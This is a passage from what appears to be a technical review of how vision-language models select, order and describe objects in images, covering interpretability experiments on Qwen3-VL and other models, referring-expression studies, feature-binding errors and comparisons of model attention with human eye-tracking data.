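reverse direction = average with the instruction − average without it

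Adding this vector in layers 20 to 28 made the model count panels from the right. It also changed free narration, in which the model was told to describe each panel in order. The rank correlation between order of mention and right-to-left order rose from −0.78 to +0.46, and 65% of the narrations began with the last panel. In some narrations, the model first wrote that it would go "from right to left", so part of the effect may come from the model following its own text rather than from the vector acting on each choice of panel.

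The researchers used the same method to compute a vector for each of the 720 possible orders, but only the reverse order gave strong control, at 91.3%. The others reached about 40%, although the model followed every one of them when the prompt stated it. Gandikota and Bau suggest that the model has a single internal direction for "reverse", but has to refer back to the prompt after each panel to follow an arbitrary order.

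The instruction heads and the reverse direction act in overlapping layers, so the heads may be what normally supplies this direction.

### Repeated objects

If Qwen3-VL-8B uses the answers it has already written to track its progress, it should repeat itself when it can't use them. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the comma token's attention to the last written letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon instead left 99.8% of answers unchanged.

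They found a similar effect in COCO photographs with questions such as "What animals are in this image?". When the comma could not attend to the object the model had just described, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

The table compares models on two of the list tests. The first column of figures shows how often, at the best layer, a copied comma made the target continue after the source's last panel. The second shows how often the model repeated a letter when the comma could not attend to that letter.

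| Model | Continued after the copied place | Repeated the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3-8B | 94% | 56% |
| Pixtral-12B | 89% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86% | 97% |

The researchers used slightly different code for the last three models. With that code, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99% and 82%, so small differences between the rows mean little.

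The two smallest models have a less distinct cursor. In the 4B model, the copied state often led to the panel just visited instead of the next one. The 2B model gave both correct answers in only 48.0% of the list pairs to begin with, and blocking made its output break down instead of repeat. The cursor has appeared in every model family that could do the list task reliably, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Idefics3-8B could not, so they could not be tested for it.

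### Skipped objects

Gandikota and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B longer strips of ten panels, seven of which matched the question. Without any intervention, the model completed 75.8% of the lists without an error. It repeated a letter in only 0.1% of its answers but skipped at least one matching panel in 3.2%.

When the model skipped a panel, the cursor, its record of the last panel written, was usually still correct. A probe on the comma identified that panel in 92.1% of skips, compared with 97.5% of correct answers. The gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers. In 68.3% of skips, they attended most to the panel that the model wrote next. The error therefore seems to arise when the model selects the next panel, not when it records the last one.

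The model was more likely to skip the right panel when it first had to pass over one with a different shape. It had to do this in 71.4% of the cases where it skipped, but in only 28.2% of those where it answered correctly. If the same holds for photographs, a model listing the dogs in a park could be more likely to miss one when other things stand between it and the last dog it listed. This is a guess, because the researchers studied skips only in the strips.

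### Position and importance in free description

Gandikota and colleagues used lists because an open description gives researchers little control over which objects the model mentions and in what order. A list question also specifies what belongs in the answer, whereas "Describe this image" leaves the model to select which objects to mention as well as which comes next.

Importance had little influence on the order of mention in these experiments, because the panels were all the same size, as were the paired photographs in the left-first test. In an ordinary photograph, a small bicycle may stand on the left and a large tractor on the right. Position would then favour mentioning the bicycle first, but image encoders represent large objects more strongly, and Abbasi and colleagues found that most training captions mention the largest object early. None of the experiments described here tests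 the effect of position against that of size.

A model that starts with the tractor can't rely on a cursor alone, because "done up to the tractor" would also cover the bicycle. It would have to go back for the bicycle later without repeating the tractor. Qwen3-VL-8B can do something like this. In the out-of-order lists, it returned to earlier panels and usually skipped those it had already written. In a photograph, though, "after" has a less clear meaning, because objects overlap and don't form neat rows.

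The evidence from photographs is compatible with the same mechanism but doesn't establish it. When the model listed objects in COCO images, the gaze heads at the comma attended more to the object named next than to the one just named in 83.6% of cases. This shows that attention had usually shifted by the comma, but not whether the model chose the next object for its position or its importance. Gandikota and colleagues also haven't traced the repetitions that models produce spontaneously when describing photographs, which may have causes other than a lost record of progress.

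## Which properties are named and when they go to the wrong object

Once a model has selected an object, it can give only the object's name or also mention its colour, size, material or any text written on it. A mug on a desk could become "a mug", "a small blue mug" or "the mug that says BOSS". All three may be true, so researchers have no clear standard for judging which is best when a model describes an image freely. They mostly study a narrower task instead, called referring expression generation, in which a speaker describes one object so that a listener can pick it out from the others. A property is useful in this task if it rules out at least one of the other objects.

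### A rule for choosing properties

Dale and Reiter (1995), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, proposed the incremental algorithm, a simple procedure for choosing which properties to name when referring to an object. It considers properties in a fixed order of preference, such as colour, then size, then material. It keeps each property that rules out at least one remaining rival object, and it stops when no rivals are left. It never removes a property it has kept, and it always includes the noun.

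In this invented example, the speaker means the first of three mugs:

| Object | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Blue | Small | Ceramic |
| Rival 1 | Blue | Large | Ceramic |
| Rival 2 | Red | Large | Ceramic |

"Blue" excludes rival 2, so the algorithm keeps it. "Small" then excludes rival 1, and the algorithm stops before it reaches the material, producing "the small blue mug". "The small mug" would have been enough, because both rivals are large, but the algorithm had already kept the colour. It would have produced the shorter description if size had come before colour in the order of preference. Using a fixed order avoids comparing every combination of properties, but sometimes adds a redundant word.

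### How models and people refer to objects

Vision-language models use far more redundant words than this, and their descriptions identify the object less often than people's do. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, collected 1,485 images, each with one target object. For each kind of object, about two thirds of the images contained several of that kind. They asked models to describe the target so that it could not be confused with anything else. In a second prompt, they also asked for the shortest description that would do. The table gives the success rate with human judges and the irrelevant-content score, both in per cent.

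| Model | Success, default prompt | Success, brief prompt | Irrelevant, default prompt | Irrelevant, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 51.7 | 89.8 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-34B | 46.5 | 36.8 | 92.9 | 56.1 |
| MiniCPM-V | 45.1 | 45.8 | 93.0 | 72.9 |
| CogVLM | 26.7 | 33.5 | 26.4 | 29.9 |

People scored 92.2% for success with 9.2% irrelevant content when they spoke, and 89.3% with 7.3% irrelevant content when they wrote. Asking GPT-4o to be brief removed much of the irrelevant content but also lowered its success, so the model must have cut some properties the listener needed. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current commercial systems.

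People often used a simple place word, as in "eggs benedict on the left", while models tended to combine visual features. Common automatic scores don't always reflect how well a description identifies the object. A score based on CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, gave GPT-4o 80.8 and human speakers 71.6, although the human descriptions were much better at identifying the object.

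Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tested whether training could make a model's choices more like people's. They started with Molmo-7B, an open model from 2024, and trained a second model to predict where a listener's eyes would move as each word arrived. In one version of the training, each word that Molmo wrote earned a reward for moving the predicted gaze closer to the target:

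reward = (distance before the word − distance after it) / distance at the start

If the gaze starts 400 pixels from a bowl, "bottom" moves it to 160 pixels away, and "left" then moves it onto the bowl, the two words score 0.6 and 0.4, the share of the starting distance that each removed. A word that doesn't move the gaze, which might be true of "brownish", scores 0.

The researchers then read the descriptions aloud to people, who clicked on the object they thought the speaker meant.

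| Speaker | Average words | Right object | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, untrained for this task | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Rewarded for moving the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| Rewarded if the gaze reached the object at any point | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Rewarded only if a model listener chose correctly | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

The model with the shortest descriptions was the only one that relied mostly on place words, as people did. It matched the original model's success with about a quarter of the words, but was still 17 points below people. Where a person wrote "bowl on bottom left", the model produced only "Bottom-left". In a sample of 50 images, training on gaze reduced the number of unnecessary words per description from about 13 to 3, but made more descriptions ambiguous.

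An image description can be long without being bad. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), 30 people compared descriptions and preferred the more specific one even when it was as long as a wordier alternative.

A property's usefulness also depends on the other objects. "The dark one" can refer to a medium blue patch if the others are pale, but not if they are black. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests models as listeners, using colour patches and colour grids. The models had trouble interpreting colour descriptions in context, although the task is straightforward for pairs of people. Such a model would probably also struggle to choose the right colour word as the speaker.

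Each surplus word from the incremental algorithm ruled out at least one other object when the algorithm added it, whereas most of Molmo's surplus words ruled out none. One plausible reason is that models learn mainly from captions, which rarely have to distinguish one object in a picture from another. None of these studies examined the models' internal workings, so it is unknown how a model comes to write "brownish" before "left".

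### Heads for text, shapes and drawn objects

Researchers know more about how a model retrieves a property than about how it selects one. Gandikota and colleagues found that the same binding heads locate a panel by its colour or shape, but the gaze heads that then read the panel are partly specialised for letters or for drawn objects.

Researchers disagree about how specialised the attention heads for written text are. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports that these heads differ in function from retrieval heads, which copy a needed item from earlier in the input, and that they are more numerous and their activation depends less on context. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that the two kinds overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. After further training for reading, most of the heads in these models stayed the same and only their relative importance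 changed. On this account, reading text relies heavily on general copying heads.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* that the attention heads for reading text can also name things that contain no text. They placed random English words on photographs and asked four models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, to transcribe the words. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and ranked the heads by the probability the lens gave to the right word. Replacing the output of the top 10% of heads with an average stopped the models from reading. Doing the same to random late-layer heads had a smaller effect.

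In one test, Qwen3-VL-8B was about to transcribe the word "bike" from a picture that also showed a bird. The model instead wrote "feathers" when the researchers forced the top heads to attend to the bird's wing, and "branch" when they forced them to attend to a branch.

The researchers turned this test into a tool that can be applied to any image token. Each head uses one matrix, V, to compute a value from a token and another, O, to convert the value for the residual stream. They added up the products of these matrices over the top heads:

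L = Σ OV

If each of these heads put all its attention weight on one token with vector x, their combined output would be Lx. The logit lens converts Lx into words. This produced meaningful words for image tokens as early as the backbone's input, where the ordinary logit lens gives mostly noise. For example, a token over a cloud yielded "cloud".

The words correspond only roughly to places in the image. When Feucht and colleagues used them to mark out objects in COCO photographs with Qwen3-VL-8B, the average overlap with the true outlines was 0.19, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary logit lens scored 0.16 and random heads 0.17.

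These heads only partly overlap with the gaze heads. Of the 100 gaze heads that Gandikota and Bau picked by where they attend, 29 are among the top text-reading heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 10 expected by chance. It is also unclear how much models need the text-reading heads for tasks other than reading. In Qwen3-VL-2B, disabling them had no effect on yes/no and counting questions, and hurt performance on other questions only slightly more than disabling random heads did. The heads can evidently put many kinds of content into words, but the model may normally use other heads to do this.

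### Changing the name but not the look

Feucht and colleagues also used L in reverse. Starting from the model's output vector for a word, they computed the direction in the image tokens that would make the heads deliver that word. To replace an ant with an iPod, they edited every image token at every layer:

new x = x − λ · ant + 4λ · iPod

Here "ant" and "iPod" are the two directions, and λ is how much of the ant direction the token contains. If a token over the ant has λ = 2, it loses 2 units of "ant" and gains 8 of "iPod". A token over a leaf has λ near zero, so it hardly changes.

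Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish". The iPod had taken on the ant's colour and surface. In another picture, the researchers replaced a tractor with a revolver in Qwen3-VL-8B. The wheels, the licence plate and the driver remained, and the model wrote that someone had modified a revolver to look like a classic car.

These two examples bear on an old question about whether image recognition networks name an object by its shape or by its texture. In both, the name changed with the edited direction while the texture and many of the parts stayed the same. The model must therefore represent an object's name at least partly separately from both cues. But the edit changed the name directly, so it doesn't show which cue the model normally uses to choose a name. Testing this would take pictures in which the cues conflict, such as the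 outline of an ant filled with the texture of orange peel. If the model wrote "ant", shape would have outweighed texture.

### When a property goes to the wrong object

If a model encodes colours and shapes separately, it can get every property right and still pair them wrongly. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. A model that represented only these colours and shapes could not tell the two images apart, and it might report a blue square in the first. Keeping the right properties together is called binding. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures information about properties separately from information about which of them belong together.

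Molmo described one target as "a white bowl with a red border". Wright and Suhr had marked the target with a red box, so the model may have attributed the box's colour to the bowl.

Assouel and colleagues measured the effect of shared features with their caption task, in which Qwen2-VL-7B had to describe the one shape missing from the caption. In the shared-features condition, a 4×4 grid held all 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, so each object shared its colour with three others and its shape with another three. In the distinct-features condition, the researchers chose the features of the 16 objects from nine colours and nine shapes.

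| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4×4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

When objects shared features, the pointer to the missing object was weaker, both at the caption's words and at the last token. The researchers suspected that this lowered accuracy. To repair the pointer, they replaced the last token's residual stream at layer 18 with an average from images where the objects had distinct features and the missing object was in the same place. In both grids, this recovered about half of the accuracy lost to shared features.

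Replacing the weak pointer with a clean one prevents half of the errors, which shows that the weak pointer causes them. The other half may come from later steps, such as reading the properties at the right place, or from side effects of overwriting the token's whole state. Accuracy with distinct features also drops from 0.99 to 0.79 in the larger grid. Sixteen objects drawn from nine colours and nine shapes must repeat some of each, but shared features can't explain the drop unless those few repeats matter a great deal. The number of objects probably matters in its own right.

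The accuracy figures also do not show how many errors were wrong pairings. The grid with shared features contains every combination of colour and shape, so a model that wrongly answers "blue square" may have joined the colour of one object to the shape of another, or correctly described the wrong object.

### Interference between similar objects

Why the pointer weakens is still open, but the way attention works offers a possible explanation. Take a query for a red star that adds 2 to a token's score for the right colour and 2 for the right shape. The red star scores 4, an object that shares one feature with it scores 2, and all others score 0. In a 4×4 grid with four colours and four shapes, six objects share one feature with the red star. The softmax then gives the star a weight of 0.51 and the six partial matches a total of 0.41. If no other object were red or a star, its weight would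 be 0.78. (The scores are invented.)

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B looked for one object among 49 others, it gave more attention to those that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. They also compared the model's vectors for single objects across images. The vector for a red T was moderately similar to those for other red letters and other Ts, as expected if colour and shape have separate codes that the model can recombine. If each combination had its own code, the vector for a red T would be no closer to that for a green T than to that for a green L.

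The researchers conclude that interference between these codes causes binding errors. They show that attention goes to similar objects, but they did not test whether directly reducing that attention eliminates the errors.

### Whether pointing helps

A model could avoid interference by dealing with one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this in writing. For each object, it wrote the coordinates, then the shape and colour, and it answered after the last object. They trained a second copy to answer immediately.

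Both copies learned to count up to 10 coloured shapes. On images with 11 to 15 shapes, the copy that pointed still did well, while the other copy's accuracy dropped to 0% at the larger counts. The copy that pointed also transferred better to images whose shapes and colours were either more varied or less varied than in training. When the task was to find a target among other objects, it paid less attention to objects that resembled the target.

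The researchers also trained copies of the model that wrote a row of dots before the answer, described each object without coordinates, or gave the coordinates after the description. Putting the coordinates immediately before the description worked best, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. This order matches how models work internally, with an object's place coming before its properties. Once the coordinates are in the text, the model can use them to find the object as it generates later tokens.

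Molmo-7B's developers trained it to point to objects by writing their coordinates. Experiments on the model suggest that these coordinates reflect where it attends. At layer 19 of 28, attention was closest to the coordinates the model was writing. When the researchers replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates.

Molmo also seems to record its progress differently from Qwen3-VL-8B, whose cursor depends on the last answer. When the researchers swapped the maps so that Molmo pointed to a later object before an earlier one, it continued from the later one. Its record apparently marks the furthest object counted rather than the most recent one.

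Pointing has limits as a general remedy. Counting tests binding only indirectly, because a model can count every object correctly and still give some of them the wrong colour. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on real photographs, pointing again helped with larger counts, but both copies had trouble even with counts they had seen in training. Asking for coordinates isn't enough without extra training, since the original model did very badly at counting the shapes when given the same prompt. The training needed thousands of worked answers with the coordinates of every object, made for one task at a time, and the researchers doubt that this is feasible for a broad range of tasks. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which doesn't need worked answers, might teach models to point more generally.

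## Where people look when they describe a picture, compared with models

People also choose what to mention in a picture and in what order, and their eye movements give evidence about those choices. An eye tracker records, many times a second, where a person's eyes point. The eyes rest briefly on one spot, then jump to the next. Each rest is a fixation, and the whole sequence of rests and jumps is a scanpath.

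Each attention head has its own weights for every word, so the result of comparing a model's attention with people's gaze depends on which weights the researchers choose and how they combine them.

### People look at a thing shortly before they name it

In *What the Eyes Say About Speaking*, Griffin and Bock (2000) tracked speakers' eyes as they described pictures of simple events. The speakers began looking at each thing less than a second before they named it. Someone saying "The dog is chasing the boy" would therefore usually look at the boy while still saying the earlier words. Speakers looked at things in the order they mentioned them, even when the picture's orientation, the figures' roles or the sentence structure changed.

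According to *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation*, people describing a picture of an event divide their gaze between the figures for the first 400 to 600 milliseconds, then look at the figures in the order they mention them. Griffin and Bock found that speakers' earliest eye movements resembled those of people who only had to understand the event. They concluded that speakers choose the subject of the sentence based on their understanding of what is happening rather than on which figure stands out visually.

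When people look at an object to describe it, they spend part of that time finding its name. *Semantic processing during continuous speech production* reports that people naming a series of objects look at the first for about 500 to 700 milliseconds before moving to the second. For longer descriptions, speakers may also plan a cluster of related objects at a time and alternate between planning and speaking, an idea that *Planning to be incremental* tests.

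When Qwen3-VL-8B lists objects, its gaze heads have usually moved to the next object by the comma before that object's name, which loosely resembles how people look at an object before naming it. But the model has no equivalent of people looking longer at an object whose name is hard to find, because it runs the same number of layers for every token.

### Which objects people look at and mention

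In *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019), He, Tavakoli and colleagues had five native English speakers describe the same 1,000 images aloud, in one sentence per image, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. A description took 6.8 seconds on average, including the time spent looking before speaking. The images came with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, so the researchers could tell which object each fixation landed on.

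The speakers fixated 96% of the objects they described, but described only 44% of the objects they fixated. They looked at described objects for 1.68 seconds on average and at the others for 0.52 seconds. A fixation is therefore close to necessary for a mention, but far from sufficient. (The 96% includes fixations that came after the speaker had named the object.)

The task also changes where people look. In their study, He and colleagues compared the speakers with people from earlier work who had viewed the same images for three seconds without describing them. Those viewers fixated 87% of the described objects. The speakers fixated 95% in their first three seconds, so their extra viewing time doesn't explain the difference. The speakers also spread their gaze more widely than the viewers, who stayed closer to the centre.

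Speakers looked more at the objects they mentioned early. The first object in the sentence got 49% of the fixations on average, the second 20%, the third 15%, the fourth 10% and the fifth 5%. The figures were almost the same for the free viewers, who had no sentence to plan. This suggests that the objects themselves attract both gaze and early mention, and that the link doesn't come only from speakers looking at what they are about to say.

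Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017), in *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models*, found the same trend using 50 written captions for each of these images and gaze from the free viewers. The relation between size and order was less simple. Objects mentioned second or third were larger on average than those mentioned later, but the researchers draw no such conclusion about objects mentioned first. A caption that begins with a man and then mentions the truck behind him would fit this pattern. The pattern also fits Griffin and Bock's view that speakers start from the event, and it qualifies the finding by Abbasi and colleagues that most web captions mention the largest object early.

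Neither study separates the effect of gaze from that of object size, and a large object will get more fixations even if people look around at random. The percentages also depend on what counts as an object. Tavakoli and colleagues included background regions and found that viewers had fixated only 60% of what the captions mentioned.

Like people, the four captioning systems tested, all from 2017 or earlier, tended to mention the objects people looked at most first. These systems had learned from human captions, and at least some had no attention mechanism. A model can therefore reproduce people's order of mention without anything resembling their gaze.

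### Four captioning models and 49 people

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models on the same data to find out which part of a model makes its attention resemble human gaze. They combined two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of decoder, the part that writes the caption.

The two encoders were a convolutional network, which builds its representation from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and a vision transformer, in which patches exchange information through attention. Both divided the image into a 14 by 14 grid. The two decoders were a recurrent network with soft attention, like the captioner of Xu and colleagues, and a Transformer with four layers of eight heads, which produced 32 attention maps per word instead of one. Unlike most current vision-language models, these decoders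 attend to the image separately from the text, so the weights on the image always sum to one.

The test used 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the Describe task, 22 people described the whole scene aloud. In the Social task, another 27 picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models were first trained on about 414,000 image-caption pairs for the Describe task, then on 3,299 captions from other participants for the Social task.

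The researchers averaged a model's attention over all the words of its caption to get a single map. They turned each participant's fixations into a blurred heatmap, weighted by how long each fixation lasted, and computed the rank correlation between the two maps. They then compared this with the average correlation between two participants:

score = correlation of model with person / correlation of person with person

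The table shows this score for both tasks. It also shows how many of the 196 places a map effectively covered and how similar the maps for the two tasks were. A similarity of 1 means every place had the same rank in both maps.

| Encoder and decoder | Social | Describe | Places covered | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, recurrent | 89% | 89% | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, recurrent | 81% | 83% | about 195 | 0.77 |
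| Convolutional, Transformer | 74% | 60% | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, Transformer | 57% | 47% | 121–148 | 0.35 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18 (Social), 26 (Describe) | 0.66 |

The decoder explained 43% of the variance in the scores, compared with 9% for the encoder. The two decoders also differed in size and depth, so the attention mechanism may not account for all of the decoder's effect.

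The number of places comes from the entropy of the map:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 196, and places covered = 196^H

Here pᵢ is the share of attention on place i. H is 1 when attention is spread evenly over all 196 places and 0 when it is all on one place. For people in the Social task, H was 0.552, which is equivalent to an even spread over 18 places. The recurrent decoders' maps had an H of about 0.999, so their attention was almost perfectly even.

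Averaging over words accounts for some of this flatness. If a decoder attended to a different place for each of ten words, its average map would cover ten places. For the average map of a ten-word caption to cover 195 places, the map for a typical word must cover about 20, so these decoders evidently did not follow the description one object at a time.

Christian and colleagues see it as a strength of the Transformer decoders that their maps changed more with the task, since people's gaze also changed. But the Transformers' maps changed much more than people's gaze did, scoring 0.34 and 0.35 against 0.66 for people, where a lower figure means more change. The recurrent decoders, at 0.75 and 0.77, were closer to people. People also switched tasks simply by receiving another instruction, whereas the researchers trained each model further for the Social task.

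### How a flat map can match people's gaze

Rank correlation ignores how much one place exceeds another, which is how an almost flat map can score well. In this invented example, a person looks at four places, and two models attend to them:

| Place | Person's looking time | Flat map | Peaked map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 60% | 25.03% | 70% |
| Ball | 25% | 25.01% | 5% |
| Tree | 10% | 24.99% | 10% |
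| Sky | 5% | 24.97% | 15% |

The flat map ranks the places in the same order as the person did, so its rank correlation is 1. The peaked map puts most of its weight on the dog, as the person did, but its rank correlation is only 0.2 because it ranks the sky above the ball.

This can't fully explain the recurrent decoders' advantage. They also scored higher on five other measures in all 20 comparisons, and one of those measures uses the actual shares of attention instead of the ranks. Blurring every map by its best amount raised all the scores but didn't change the order of the four models. Flat maps may still have another advantage, because people look around a new picture to find out what is in it, and a map that gives some weight to everything can match these exploratory fixations.

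A score of 89% also suggests a closer match to people than there is, because two participants' maps correlated at only 0.27 in the Social task and 0.25 in the Describe task. The best of the four models reached 0.22 in the Describe task.

A model could score higher than the agreement between two people, even though Christian and colleagues call that agreement an upper bound. Suppose each person's gaze consists of a pattern that everyone shares plus independent individual variation. If two people's maps correlate at r, a map of the shared pattern would correlate with each person's map at √r. For r = 0.25, that is 0.5. A correlation of 0.22 is 89% of the agreement between two people but, under this assumption, less than half of what a perfect map of their shared pattern would reach.

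### Comparison with simpler maps and larger models

Christian and colleagues scored several maps that need no language. Three saliency models mark places that stand out visually, either by local contrast (Itti-Koch), by contrast with the rest of the image (GBVS) or by departing from typical image statistics (spectral residual). The centre map is people's average gaze on the other 199 photographs. Two more maps use human annotations to mark the outlines of people and the positions of faces.

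They also tested two large vision-language models, Molmo-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, without training them for the tasks. The last two columns of the table show the scores after removing the influence of the centre map.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, without centre | Describe, without centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, recurrent | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Vision transformer, recurrent | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
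| Molmo-7B | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Itti-Koch | 37% | 42% | 35% | 41% |
| GBVS | 76% | 92% | 20% | 21% |
| Spectral residual | 68% | 77% | 60% | 72% |
| Centre map | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Faces | 87% | 79% | 67% | 54% |

Although the centre map is almost the same for every photograph, it beat all four trained models in the Describe task. The outlines of people beat all four in the Social task. The comparison slightly favours these simple maps, because the researchers blurred them by the best amount and left the models' maps unchanged. Even with its best blur, the highest-scoring trained model reached 93% in the Describe task, compared with 94% for the centre map, and 92% in the Social task, compared with 98% for the outlines.

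To remove the centre's influence, the researchers used a partial correlation:

partial r = (r(m,g) − r(m,c) · r(g,c)) / √((1 − r(m,c)²)(1 − r(g,c)²))

In the formula, m is the model's map, g is a person's gaze and c is the centre map. For the convolutional-recurrent model in the Describe task, r(m,g) is 0.22, r(g,c) is 0.23 and r(m,c) is about 0.55. With these averages, the formula gives about 0.12, close to the 0.11 that the researchers computed image by image. About half of this model's match with gaze therefore came from a preference for the middle of the picture.

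The correction also weakens the main result. In the Describe task, the two models with convolutional encoders reached 54% with the recurrent decoder and 48% with the Transformer, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The recurrent decoders still did clearly better in the other three comparisons.

After the correction, Molmo's maps scored highest in the Describe task. Molmo generates text with a Transformer, so the weakness of the small Transformer decoders may not carry over to larger models. Molmo may have scored well because its developers trained it to point at objects. Qwen3.5 did much worse, but its maps were coarser (8 by 8 cells, compared with 28 by 28 for Molmo) and there were fewer attention heads to choose from.

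For every Transformer, the researchers report only the head that best matches people's gaze. Molmo's score, for example, comes from one of its 784 heads. They chose the head on some images and tested it on others, which rules out a match by luck. But the score measures how human-like that one head is, not the model's attention as a whole, and nobody tested whether the head affects the caption. Choosing the best head also favours Transformers over the recurrent decoders, which have only one attention map, so it can't explain why the small Transformers scored lower.

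The trained models' attention maps also predicted brain activity in an existing set of functional MRI recordings. The predictions were better in areas for early vision and object recognition than in the parietal cortex, which helps direct human attention. Their accuracy depended on the encoder, and the decoder had no overall effect. However, the eight people in the scanner had kept their eyes on the centre of each picture instead of describing it.

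### Comparing the order of gaze and attention

All these maps average over time, so they can't show whether a model attends to things in the same order as people do. Someone who looks at a dog for two seconds and then a ball for one produces the same map as someone who looks at the ball for one second and then the dog for two.

He and colleagues compared the order in which speakers and the soft-attention captioner attended to parts of an image. They divided each speaker's gaze into half-second pieces, made a map of each piece, and matched this sequence with the captioner's word-by-word attention maps. They used dynamic time warping, which can stretch either sequence but must keep its order. The distance between two maps was one minus their overlap, so 1 means no overlap. The average distance along the matched sequences was 0.8.

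The researchers took this as a large difference over time, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two people's gaze patterns. It also reflects both the order of attention and how widely attention is spread. If a person's gaze in one half-second covers ten of 196 places evenly and the model's attention covers all 196 evenly, the overlap is 10/196, or about 0.05, so the distance is about 0.95 whatever order the model follows. Comparing the real sequence with a shuffled one would have isolated the effect of order.

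A closer comparison needs the time of each spoken word and each fixation. In *Generating Image Descriptions via Sequential Cross-Modal Alignment Guided by Human Gaze*, Takmaz, Pezzelle and colleagues (2020) had both for 307 photographs, each described aloud in Dutch about 15 times. For each word, they built a gaze map from the fixations between the start of the previous word and the start of the current one.

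They first tested whether speakers who looked at objects in a similar order also produced similar sentences. For each photograph, they compared every pair of speakers twice, once by scanpath and once by sentence, and computed the correlation between the two sets of similarities. To compare sentences, they matched each word with the word closest in meaning in the other sentence and added two distances:

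distance = difference in meaning + |i − j| / n

Here i and j are the words' positions and n is the length of the longer sentence. If "dog" is the second word of one sentence and the eighth word of a ten-word sentence, the distance is 0 + 6/10 = 0.6. The distance between the sentences is half the sum of these distances over all the words, in both directions.

The correlation between scanpath similarity and sentence similarity was positive and significant for 81 of the 307 photographs (26%). The number fell to 73 when the researchers ignored order, so order added only eight photographs to what content alone could explain. It was still about 52 when they shuffled which sentences went with which scanpaths. People look at each thing before naming it, but over a whole description, similar scanpaths are only a weak sign of similar sentences.

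### Giving a captioning model a person's gaze

Takmaz and colleagues also supplied the gaze data to a captioning model. They darkened the parts of the photograph that people had not looked at, computed image features from the result and gave those features to the model as it generated the caption. In one version, the features were based on all the speakers' gaze combined. In two others, the features were based on a single speaker's gaze and changed with each word, so the model received something like what that speaker was looking at in that moment.

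| Gaze given to the model | Distance from people's sentences (lower is better) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.86 | 0.25 |
| All speakers combined | 5.93 | 0.10 |
| One speaker, word by word | 5.82 | 0.03 |
| One speaker, word by word, through an extra recurrent network | 5.81 | 0.15 |

The word-by-word versions did best, but by less than the variation between runs of the model without gaze, so the improvement is uncertain. Gaze had a clearer effect on word variety. The last version used 109 different words on the test photographs, compared with 63 without gaze and 813 in people's descriptions. In a kitchen scene, it also mentioned doughnuts that the original model had left out, and for another photograph it reproduced a speaker's hesitation as a string of "uh".

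These experiments give a model human gaze data, so they don't test whether its own attention follows a similar order. He et al. found almost no correlation between the quality of the soft-attention model's captions and how closely its attention matched human gaze, in place (0.01) or in time (−0.05), so a model can evidently caption images well without attending to the places where people look.

### Recent comparisons of order

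The closest recent comparison of order is Zhang (2026), *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, which used Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B. The models listed the points they would look at to remember a scene, or to search for an object in it, rather than describing the images. Zhang compared the first five points with people's first five fixations and subtracted the similarity obtained after shuffling the points. The remaining similarity was close to zero for search and somewhat higher for viewing to remember.

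Even the second result is weak evidence of a shared order. The models were prompted to rank points by how likely they were to draw attention, which may differ from the order in which people look at them. People and models also both started near the centre in this task, which could explain some of the match.

The models' points resembled people's fixations more closely in location than in order. For scenes that people had viewed in order to remember them, Qwen's points correlated at 0.48 with their pooled fixations. Maps of attention weights correlated at 0.41 to 0.42 for Qwen, but only 0.13 for Gemma. Zhang took each model's attention map from a single layer, chosen on pilot images, because no wider range of layers matched people's gaze.

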